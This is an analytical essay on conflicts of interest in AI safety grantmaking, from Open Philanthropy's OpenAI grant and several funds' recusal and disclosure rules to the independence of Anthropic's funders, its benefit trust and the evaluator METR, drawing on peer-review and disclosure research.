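A director has a conflict of interest, by any reasonable definition, when their organization gives $30 million to the employer of two of their housemates, one of them a future brother-in-law. This is true whether or not the ties affected the decision.

It is less certain how well Open Philanthropy handled the personal ties. It deserves credit for disclosing them in plain language where anyone reading about the grant could find them. Full recusal would have been awkward, because the partnership depended on Karnofsky's time and his seat on the board. But he could have worked out the terms while someone else decided whether to make the grant. Open Philanthropy could also have asked an expert with no connection to OpenAI for a written assessment. It may have done both, in which case it could have said so in one more paragraph of the announcement.

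Whether the grant was good depends on what would have happened without it. Moskovitz looked back at messages from the time, talked to Karnofsky, and saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start. Moskovitz thought OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company somewhat sooner than 2019. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders and now its chief executive, offered Open Philanthropy a board seat but was apparently relaxed about whether it accepted. These recollections are useful, but they come from the donor and from the director whose decision is in question.

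In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the EA Forum, a critic of this account compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts investors. With $100 million to spend, OpenAI would have a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and another $30 million would raise this to 73%. With $1 billion, success would be almost certain with or without the extra $30 million. Moskovitz thought the analogy was poor because investors often pay for smaller signs of progress, as they had at Vicarious, an AI company where he had been on the board. He also pointed out that OpenAI's original donors might have given more.

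The benefits of the board seat are just as hard to measure. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the agenda, but that it is difficult to show what any one board member changed. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky said the seat was meant to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. He thought that faster AI progress was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare, but that OpenAI had also done some good things and set important precedents. Karnofsky was no longer on the board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

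I would be wrong to infer from any of this that the ties caused a bad grant.

 

A conflicted decision can turn out well, and people with no ties to OpenAI could have made the same bet.

### Small grants from part-time grantmakers

In *Request for Feedback* (2020), a draft conflict-of-interest policy, a member of the Long-Term Future Fund expected a "significant fraction" of the fund's grants to go to people or organizations that its members had a past relationship with. The draft therefore treated few relationships as reasons to refuse a grant or keep a member from voting.

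Its author defended this by explaining that usually only one or two members knew enough about a project and its people to assess it, and that these members were also the most likely to have a conflict. Everyone was part-time, and the whole group could spend no more than about an hour on any one grant. If the best-informed member withdrew, the others would either reject a good project or take that member's word for it, in which case their votes would only appear independent. When the only strong supporters of a grant had a weak conflict, the fund would get extra references and usually still count those supporters' votes.

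Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that a member could abstain from the vote and still give the others information. Another suggested that the other members research the application themselves, to reduce the bias towards people already in the community. The author replied that the fund didn't have time for this. Both sides seem partly right, since a part-time committee can't investigate every friend's application from scratch, but it can choose to hire more staff or make fewer grants.

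The fund later made it easier for strangers to apply. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), its outgoing chair, Asya Bergal, describes replacing three application rounds a year with a form that anyone could use at any time. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million, an average of roughly $35,000.

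This growth weakened some of the checks on individual judgement. By 2023 one fund manager evaluated most applications, with Bergal as a second reader. Bergal described a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The fund also stopped requiring public reports on every grant, partly because it thought this gave it access to better opportunities. A former manager commented that they had decided not to return partly because they were sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles and with little supervision. That concern remained even though open applications had let more people ask for money.

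### Recommenders with a rich donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It invites evaluators, called recommenders, to assess applications. Each recommender states how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn states how much to defer to each recommender. Software uses these numbers to suggest grants, and Tallinn can make final adjustments.

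The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve recommenders, nine of whom agreed to be named, recommended $34.33 million in total in 2025. The process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes moderately. For example, AI Safety Camp's $200,000 recommendation came entirely from one of the three groups of recommenders. The process helps unusual projects that a majority would reject, but it also makes a single friend among the recommenders more useful to an applicant than under a majority vote, which would require the support of seven of the twelve.

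Two recommenders in the main group of six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, which received a recommendation of about $1.6 million. Only $46,000 of this came from the main group, and the other $1.56 million came from a separate group of three. This split is consistent with Bourgon and Soares having stayed out of decisions about their own organization, but the announcement doesn't say whether they did, and it doesn't discuss conflicts of interest. Recommenders could publicly object to a grant, and the announcement marks two grants to which at least one did.

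Applicants to the 2026 rounds used an open form, but the recommenders didn't necessarily consider every application. To guarantee consideration, the Survival and Flourishing Fund normally requires a "speculation grant", an early payment approved by a trusted person whom Tallinn or an adviser has chosen. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. This figure leaves out applicants whom the recommenders never evaluated, so it isn't a success rate for all applicants.

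### The Future Fund's regrantors

The FTX Future Fund used personal networks more deliberately. In February 2022 it invited 21 people to become regrantors, each with a budget to give away over about six months. It told them to use their networks and suggested they look for easy opportunities to support people they knew. It also promised to check their recommendations for conflicts of interest. Anyone could apply, and the fund soon expanded the scheme to more than 100 people.

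The Future Fund's update of June 2022 compares this scheme with its other methods:

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | about $31 million | about $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | about $26 million | about $380,000 |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | about $73 million | about $2.9 million |

The fund's staff directed more than half of the money themselves, including $15 million to another grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The regrantors directed much less, though they got more attention.

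The fund thought it wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects its regrantors found. It also thought it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantors' opinions any special weight. So the regrantors' contacts seem to have mattered mainly for finding projects rather than for getting weak ones approved. However, this was the fund's own assessment after only a few months.

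The open call attracted more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4% of them. The fund had hoped to find founders from outside its usual circles, but most of the applications that interested it came from effective altruists or people already working in the same areas. Commenters thought the call was a poor test of what outsiders could offer because it was open for only three weeks. One commenter, who followed both effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, didn't hear about the fund until after the deadline.

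### What trust buys

The different methods also varied in speed, though funders measure this in different ways:

| Method | How applicants got in | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | Open form, at any time | Median response of 29 days |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculation grants, 2026 | Open form, at any time | Most paid within a month of approval |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, full round, 2026 | Open form, then usually a speculation grant | Six to eight months |
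| Future Fund, regrantors, 2022 | A regrantor found or chose them | Usually approved within 72 hours of submission |
| Future Fund, open call, 2022 | Public form, for three weeks | Decisions on most within about two weeks |

A Future Fund regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund Leach to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours. The speed mattered because Leach had a pending offer from a law firm, and chose the grant instead. But the regrantor found Leach through the paper, not through a friend. The grant was fast because one person had the authority to act, and funders can give people that authority without asking them to fund their friends.

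Relying on a grantmaker's personal knowledge also makes much more sense for small grants, such as a student's summer stipend, than for large ones. Of the 168 regrants, 110 were for less than $50,000, and these averaged about $18,000. If a thorough investigation took 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it would cost $4,000, or more than a fifth of such a grant. That is only about 0.01% of the $30 million OpenAI grant, for which Open Philanthropy could easily have paid for several independent opinions.

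The third argument is that trusted individuals can support people a committee would overlook, such as a self-taught researcher with no publications. This is true of people the grantmaker has met, but an equally promising researcher with neither credentials nor a contact may do better with a committee that reads every application.

The Future Fund added to this disadvantage by not publishing the names of its regrantors. People outside the network couldn't tell whom to approach, while the regrantors' acquaintances might know or guess. Defenders of this policy reasonably argued that applicants would have swamped regrantors with requests and tailored projects to their tastes, and that regrantors would have wondered whether new friends only wanted money. One commenter reported that a former grantmaker had left the work partly because of flattery. The commenter also acknowledged that private regranting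 carried a risk of nepotism, which the open call had previously balanced. By then, the fund had decided not to run another open call in the next few months.

### Open applications in 2026

By 2026 a stranger could apply to most of these funders without an introduction, but open applications have mostly supplemented personal judgement rather than replaced it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds. Anyone eligible could apply, but people chosen for their judgement decided who advanced, and recommenders could also ask organizations they liked to apply.

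The fund also can't support independent researchers unless a charity has already agreed to receive the money on their behalf. In 2025 Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, did this for several researchers. Those whom Lightcone's staff already know will probably find this easier to arrange than those they don't.

None of these funders seems to have published success rates for applicants with and without a personal tie to someone involved in the decision. The Long-Term Future Fund could calculate them from its own files if its managers recorded whom they knew before reading each application. The rates would show how much an open application form helps someone who knows nobody at the fund, but a higher rate for applicants with ties wouldn't prove favouritism, since the people managers know may also have better projects.

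## What do funders have to disclose, and do their rules reduce bias?

AI safety funders generally require their staff to tell colleagues about close personal ties to applicants, but the funders rarely disclose these ties to the public. Research on other funders suggests that a tie to a reviewer can help an applicant even when that reviewer takes no part in the decision, and that disclosing a conflict can make advice more biased. An assessment by someone with no tie to the applicant is probably the best remedy, though such people often know less about the work.

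### What each safeguard can fix

A grant investigator who is friends with an applicant may unintentionally overrate the project. If the investigator discloses the friendship internally, the people who approve grants can read the recommendation more sceptically. They still have to guess how much to discount it, and the recommendation may leave out doubts that the investigator would have raised about a stranger.

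Public disclosure lets outsiders look for patterns, such as a fund that repeatedly funds one manager's friends. The prospect of publicity may make staff more careful. But disclosure usually comes after the decision, and readers who haven't seen the application can't tell whether a particular grant was a mistake.

An independent reviewer can correct the investigator's overrating, especially if the reviewer forms an opinion before reading the investigator's. But if both learned the subject from the same people, they may share mistakes that the reviewer can't correct. A reviewer who hopes for the investigator's support in the next grant round isn't very independent either.

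Recusal takes away the investigator's vote and, in its strict form, their chance to argue for the grant. The funder also loses the investigator's knowledge of the applicant, and colleagues may still go easy on a coworker's friend.

### Open Philanthropy stops publishing disclosures

Open Philanthropy used to disclose relationships in its public grant write-ups, as it did for the OpenAI grant in March 2017. It generally stopped in August 2017 and, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few where people had already discussed the relationship in public or where readers needed to know about it to understand the basic case for a grant.

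Open Philanthropy said that its view of what was important to publish had changed, and that some disclosures "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy" of staff and grantees. Investigators still had to disclose relevant relationships internally, and decision-makers considered these before approving any grant. Open Philanthropy also argued that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean passing over some of its best opportunities. This is a reasonable argument against automatic refusal, but not for keeping ties private, because a funder can make such a grant and publicly disclose the tie.

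Removing old disclosures is harder to defend than no longer publishing new ones. The information was already public, and removing it made it much harder for researchers to count how often Open Philanthropy had funded people its staff knew. But if the disclosures had stayed up, a relationship that ended in 2015 could have appeared in searches for a grantee's name for decades. Open Philanthropy could have met both concerns by replacing the details with a note that a conflict had existed.

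### Coefficient Giving's rules in 2026

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires each grant investigator to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, people who support the investigator financially, former employers, and professional mentors and mentees. The policy doesn't name housemates, but investigators must also list anything else that might create a conflict.

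Investigators must update the list at least once a year, and Coefficient Giving encourages them to add new conflicts as they arise. At the start of every investigation or renewal, they must also make sure their manager and any other approvers know about any conflict. This matters because a friendship can develop between annual updates.

Coefficient Giving's legal team reviews the disclosures, consults the organization's leaders and sometimes the investigator, and recommends what to do. The investigator may simply have to tell the other approvers, have an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, or withdraw altogether. The recommendation depends on how strong the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether a suitable reviewer is available. The last condition is practical, but it makes the safeguards weakest in small, specialized fields, where investigators are most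 likely to know the applicants.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy summarized its policy slightly differently on its website. Its lawyers drew up a list of "material conflicts" that required investigators to take certain steps, whereas Coefficient Giving's lawyers now recommend steps. This may only be a change in wording, since the newer summary still refers to "required" steps. The older summary also gave examples, including an investigator who handles a grant to a friend or romantic partner.

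The newer summary adds a section on nonprofit boards. Coefficient Giving generally discourages its staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because board members owe the nonprofit confidentiality and loyalty. It suggests observing board meetings or giving detailed feedback instead. It still allows board service under certain conditions, so it would discourage an arrangement like Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI but might permit it.

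The rules on money are more exact than those on friendship. An investigator who can't politely refuse a gift from a grantee must report it if it is worth more than $50, but investigators decide for themselves who counts as a "close friend". Coefficient Giving tells staff to disclose when in doubt and promises never to hold excessive disclosure against them, but it may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue.

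Outsiders can check very little about how Coefficient Giving applies its conflict-of-interest rules. Its summary doesn't say how many conflicts staff declare, how often anyone withdraws, or how often approvers reject a grant because of a conflict. As a result, outsiders can't rule out favouritism, and Coefficient Giving can't easily show critics that its rules work.

### Partners, housemates and friends at smaller funders

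The Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 draft, *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, was much more specific. A fund member had sufficient reason to withdraw if they were a close relative of an applicant, or if they had a romantic or sexual relationship with the applicant that was current or had ended less than a year earlier. If a substantial romance had ended more than a year earlier, the member could still vote, but the fund would make the relationship public if it awarded the grant. "Substantial" meant roughly more than three dates or longer than two weeks.

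Housemates fell under the same rule as those former partners. Members also had to disclose close friends, defined as people they spent roughly four hours a month with, either one-to-one or in a small group. They had to disclose past collaborations that involved at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work, but not ordinary friendships.

Some commenters thought these rules far too lenient, and one wanted members to withdraw from decisions about close friends and active collaborators. The draft's author objected that this would punish grantmakers and promising projects for getting to know each other. The author preferred to disclose a lot and let donors decide whether the fund had made bad grants as a result.

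EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, later adopted a stricter working policy. It counted close friendships, close working relationships and shared housing as potential conflicts. By default, a fund manager with one of these ties stayed out of the discussion and the vote, but could still give information, as a referee would. The manager didn't have to specify the kind of relationship, and the fund didn't have to publish it. If recusal left nobody able to evaluate a grant, EA Funds would look for another good grantmaker. If it couldn't find one, it would prefer an evaluation by someone with a conflict to no evaluation. The fund had moved towards more recusal and less public disclosure, the opposite of what the draft's author wanted.

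Ordinary workplace rules deal with cases like giving a contract to your brother's company. Wise (2023), in *COI policies for grantmakers*, argues that these rules don't prepare grantmakers for a social circle that sees them as a source of money for itself and its friends. Wise suggests that grantmakers disclose friends and housemates without necessarily withdrawing, and that they avoid dating people they have given grants to. A grantmaker who wants privacy could say only that they have a conflict and shouldn't be involved. Wise also quotes the rules of an unnamed grantmaking programme that let people propose grants to friends, employees and even themselves, subject to extra screening. The only grants it more or less ruled out were those to romantic partners.

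The Survival and Flourishing Fund's public guidance for its 2026 rounds has no rule on partners, housemates or friends. In its 2021 round, recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and the group voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and couldn't direct money to that applicant. This reduced an applicant's chances less than recusal from a committee would, because the fund supports projects that any one recommender strongly favours.

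The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the amounts each group of recommenders supported but doesn't list conflicts or recusals. One group, the three-person Freedom Track, recommended $33,000 for the Balsa Policy Institute. Zvi Mowshowitz, who leads Balsa, was one of the three. If the 2021 practice still applied, the $33,000 came from the other two members' recommendations, but the announcement doesn't explain how the fund handled his conflict. Six of that year's twelve recommenders were anonymous, so readers couldn't check for ties between them and the grantees. The people who approve speculation grants can also remain anonymous.

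Mowshowitz has disclosed much more than the fund requires. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2025) put Balsa at the top of a list of recommended charities, under a heading that made the connection obvious, and said the role was unpaid. Mowshowitz also named Lightcone as the best choice of all, after disclosing a seat on the board of its former parent organization and long relationships with everyone involved. Readers can't tell how much those relationships influenced the ranking, but they know to look for a second opinion.

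According to thezvi, Tallinn created the fund largely so that he wouldn't have to make donation decisions himself and could talk to people without wondering whether they wanted money. This reduces the personal pressure on him but moves some of it to the recommenders, which is a good reason to let them stay anonymous.

### Public funders and the law

Public research funders often set stricter rules. At the federally funded Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), a conflict exists if an outside observer would have reasonable grounds to doubt someone's impartiality. SNSF's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)* counts close friendship, cohabitation, special personal enmity and close collaboration in the past five years as conflicts. A person with a conflict may not read the application or listen to the discussion of it, and being harsher on a friend doesn't help, since "extra-strict evaluation cannot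 compensate for a COI". Having advised someone to submit the application is also a conflict. That rule would bar many AI safety grantmakers from reviewing applications, since they often encourage promising people to apply.

The Swedish Research Council similarly requires anyone with a disqualifying conflict to report it immediately, take no part in handling the application, and leave the room during the decision.

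Rules in the United States vary more. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, federal peer review regulations cover a reviewer's close relatives, including domestic partners, and people the reviewer has worked closely with in the past three years. The regulations don't list friends, but officials may exclude a reviewer whose impartiality a reasonable person would question. The National Science Foundation asks its reviewers about any other relationship that might affect their judgement, and gives close personal friendship as an example. Federal ethics rules also cover members of a government employee's household, so a programme officer's current housemate would count.

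Private foundations face a narrower legal test. Federal tax law penalizes "self-dealing", which broadly means financial transactions between a foundation and its insiders. Insiders include major donors and the foundation's managers, the spouses, parents, children and grandchildren of both, and companies in which these people together hold more than 35%. The definition doesn't cover siblings, unmarried partners, housemates or friends. The penalty is a tax that starts at 10% of the amount involved for each year and can reach 200% if nobody reverses the transaction.

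Foundations' policies sometimes borrow these legal categories. For example, the Mellon Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest and Disclosure Policy* defines a related entity as one in which a covered person or their relatives own at least 35%. This test works well for family businesses but doesn't cover friendships, which make up most of the ties in AI safety. A foundation can therefore obey the self-dealing law while its staff recommend grants to their closest friends, and the law lets funders decide whether that is acceptable.

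### A former housemate asks for $200,000

Suppose an investigator shared a house with a researcher for two years. They moved out 18 months ago, have never dated or worked together, and still meet once a month for a two-hour dinner. The researcher now applies for $200,000.

| Rules | Must the investigator report the tie? | Can the investigator take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Probably, as a close friendship or another possible conflict | It depends on the legal team's recommendation |
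| *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020 draft) | No, though the draft encourages it if relevant | Yes |
| EA Funds' later working policy | Yes, if the friendship could significantly bias them | By default only as a source of information |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2021 practice | Yes, if they consider it a conflict | If the group agrees it is one, only to answer questions |
| Wise's suggestions | Yes | Yes |
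| SNSF | Yes, if the friendship is close or long-lasting | No, and they can't see the file |
| NIH peer review | Not as a relative or colleague | Probably |
| US self-dealing law | No | Yes |

Small changes in the facts can change the result. If the two still lived together, the 2020 draft would require the fund to publish that but still let the investigator vote. If they had dinner every week, they would pass the four-hour threshold and count as close friends. If they had dated until ten months ago, the investigator would have grounds to withdraw. The draft has no category for former housemates, although two years in the same house could easily create more loyalty than 50 hours of joint work.

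The Survival and Flourishing Fund only recommends grants and generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards, so whoever paid the grant would have to check on the work.

A funder could ask the investigator to write down what they know about the researcher, such as whether the researcher finishes projects, and have someone else make the decision. That person should read the application before the investigator's account. An independent assessment would cost $4,000, or 2% of the grant, which seems reasonable for a decision that others can trust.

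### What research shows about reviewers' ties

The best-known study of personal ties in grant review is *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), by Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold. It examined 114 applications for 20 postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council. Wennerås and Wold used freedom of information law to get the reviewers' scores, then compared the scores for scientific competence with the applicants' publications. Men scored higher than equally productive women, and applicants with a tie to a committee member scored higher than equally productive applicants without one. The two advantages were about the same size, and Wennerås and Wold estimated that a woman needed roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science* to score as high as a man.

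The council already barred reviewers from scoring applicants they had ties to, so the higher scores came from the other committee members. Publication records may not have reflected some real strengths of the connected applicants, and 114 applications is a small sample. But the result suggests that excluding one reviewer does little if the others know whose student or collaborator they are judging. *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008), by Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten, examined later Swedish applications and found that women had a 10% advantage in scores, while applicants tied to a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15%.

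Ties can also bring useful knowledge. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li studied nearly 100,000 applications to the NIH, treating a reviewer as close to an applicant's work if the reviewer had cited it. Li compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant's work raised the applicant's chance of funding by about 2%, which suggests bias. But committees with reviewers close to the work were better at identifying projects that would lead to influential research. Li estimated that ignoring such reviewers would lower the quality of the funded research by 2% to 3%.

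A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose an outsider's assessments have a typical random error of 1, while an insider's have a random error of 0.5 but also overrate friends by 0.5. The insider's average squared error when assessing friends is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, compared with 1 for the outsider. The insider remains more accurate until the bias reaches about 0.87. But unlike random error, the bias always helps the insider's friends, so a funder that cares about fairness should switch to the outsider at a smaller bias.

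Li's findings support using experts in an applicant's field as reviewers more than using the applicant's friends. A reviewer can cite an applicant's papers without having met them, and the NIH already excluded reviewers who had recently worked with an applicant. A housemate may be as biased as a close collaborator but know much less about the research.

Independence also has drawbacks. In a 2026 post, *SFF is very suboptimal*, a first-time recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund complained that many recommenders lacked experience and the information about organizations that professional grantmakers have. Nobody was responsible for following an applicant from year to year. The fund replied that recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form an opinion on only 50. Changing the recommenders each year probably limits favouritism, but new recommenders may have to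 rely on an applicant's reputation, which also favours people with connections.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had a closer look, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others earned more when the estimates were too high. Half of the estimators advised by the second group knew how their adviser was paid.

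| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate by about $4 more. The estimators discounted the advice further, but by less than $3, so they ended up worse off than they would have been without the disclosure. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt freer to do so because they had given fair warning.

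Unlike these advisers, a grant investigator usually wants good projects to succeed and will work with the same approvers again. An approver can also read the application or ask for another opinion, which the students couldn't do. But an approver who hears "I know this person well, but I really think they're excellent" still, like the students, doesn't know how much to discount the praise. They may even take the closeness as a sign that the praise is well informed.

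Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In later experiments, reported in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict often turned it down if they would have to disclose it. An investigator has a similar choice if a colleague is free to take the application. A disclosure rule may therefore help mainly by encouraging investigators to hand over their friends' applications, which only works if the funder has enough staff.

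### Privacy and public accountability

Public disclosure exposes the grantee as well as the grantmaker. A 24-year-old who applies for a small stipend hasn't chosen a public role, and may not want future employers to read about a former relationship with a fund manager. Disclosure would also out some people to their families. If disclosures stay online permanently, staff may define their friendships more narrowly or avoid mentioning them.

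Public accountability matters more when a fund depends on public donations. One commenter on the *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* compared Open Philanthropy to a private company, whose few owners can ask for any information they want, and the Long-Term Future Fund to a listed company, whose many shareholders depend on what it publishes. The commenter still trusted Open Philanthropy significantly less because it had stopped publishing disclosures. The comparison is helpful, but it understates how much a large private funder's decisions affect other people. Rejected applicants have few other funders to apply to, and a $30 million grant can change a field.

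Funders could disclose much of what the public needs to know without naming anyone's partner. A yearly report might show, for example, that investigators declared ties in 60 of 400 grants, withdrew from 20, and got an independent review in 25. For grants above $1 million, a funder could add that a staff member with a close personal tie to the grantee took no part in the decision. At a fund with three managers, acquaintances might guess who it was, so very small funds may have to publish only yearly totals.

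Nobody seems to have measured whether any AI safety funder's rules reduce bias. A funder could do this by sending a random sample of applications, with and without declared ties, to outside reviewers who don't know which are which. If the funder scores applicants higher than the reviewers do, and the gap is larger for those with ties, its staff either know something good about these applicants or are favouring them. Checking how the projects turned out a few years later would help to show which. If the gap typically varies by about one point between applications, roughly 63 applications of each kind would be enough to reliably detect a half-point difference between the two groups. A fund with as many applicants as the Long-Term Future Fund could probably collect the sample within a year or two.

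## How independent of Anthropic are its safety funders and evaluators?

Anthropic has close ties to the people who fund AI safety work, including a marriage, early investments and several job moves. The organizations that evaluate its models have looser ties to it, but they need its permission to see most of the important information. There is no public evidence that these ties have changed an evaluator's findings. METR, the nonprofit evaluator to which Anthropic has given unusually deep access, has published some findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. The ties have mattered more since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, because many people in the field own shares or hope for donations from people who do.

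### A marriage, early investors and job moves

Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had earlier shared a house with her and her brother Dario, now the chief executive. Anthropic didn't announce the hire, but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman (2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*) after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile. The company said he was a "member of the technical staff" who reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and worked on the responsible scaling policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models.

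This reporting line keeps Karnofsky from working directly for his wife, but it provides little separation, since Kaplan is one of her six co-founders and she also chairs the board. Karnofsky no longer has a say in Open Philanthropy's grants, so the marriage gives Anthropic no direct influence over the funder today. The conflict was more serious in the years after Anthropic's founding in 2021, when a leader of the field's largest funder was married to the president of a company that many grantees studied or criticized.

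Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy on 31 October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude model. He had spent nearly seven years on a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Ajeya Cotra, who wrote some of the reports from that work, is now at METR. So of two people who worked on the same questions at a funder, one now works at Anthropic and the other at an organization that evaluates it.

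Such a move can affect decisions before it happens, because a grantmaker who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy it. It also creates a financial interest afterwards, since shares make up much of the pay at AI companies.

Three of the biggest donors to AI safety were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX later invested $500 million, and its bankruptcy managers sold the shares to repay customers. The three donors' investments are now a tiny part of the total Anthropic has raised, which Mowshowitz (2026) puts at $141 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

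Moskovitz has since moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise. How much this matters depends on how much of a funder's assets the shares make up. If the share price halves, a funder with 5% of its assets in Anthropic loses 2.5% of what it can spend, while one with 50% loses 25%.

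*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the Anthropic shares of two charities. The charities keep their financial interest in the company but give up their votes, a shareholder's usual way of objecting to what a company does.

Much more of this money is coming. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company's accounts give a partial view of the enormous sums about to reach nonprofits. A safety organization that depends on these gifts could find it hard to call for rules that would halve Anthropic's value. Funders can reduce the problem by selling the shares soon after they receive them, but the organization would still want future gifts.

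### The trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on its own commercial interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Trustees get no shares, but they reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for the part-time job. "Disinterested" may therefore be a little strong, since they could lose that income.

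The five trustees whom Anthropic named in 2023 all had links to Open Philanthropy or GiveWell, from which it grew:

- Jason Matheny had founded a research centre with Open Philanthropy's money.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a global health charity that it funded.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell.
- Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy on AI and had lived with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei.
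- Zachary Robinson had been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff.

Matheny and Christiano left the trust within a year. These links made it more likely that the trustees would agree with the founders about which risks mattered, and Christiano would have had to oversee a former housemate. None of the links gave a trustee a reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise.

Some newer trustees made their careers largely outside effective altruism. For example, Anthropic has appointed Ben Bernanke, the economist who chaired the US Federal Reserve. This helps with independence but perhaps not with knowledge of AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

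How much the trust's independence matters also depends on how much power it has. The founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Who pays METR

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, by which it means that they own none of its equity and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on ownership and financial independence but less well on operational independence.

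METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, foundations such as Pew and Packard, the UK's AI Security Institute, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies.

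This avoids a familiar problem in auditing, where a company can punish a critical auditor by hiring another. Anthropic accepts that risk with Accenture, a consulting firm it pays to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded, when announcing the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Unlike METR, Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as in established industries. Apollo has a point, because an evaluator that refuses fees has to please donors instead.

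METR accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of income. That seems fair for tokens that METR uses in its other research and engineering, because it would otherwise have to buy them, but it seems too harsh for tokens used to test the donor's own model, because METR couldn't run those tests without them. METR could publish the value of each kind every year.

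SE Gyges also traces some of METR's recent funding to a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at RAND, a research organization. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits to having no proof. If so, METR would be relying partly on a funder whose main donor invested in Anthropic, but Anthropic itself would still not be paying METR.

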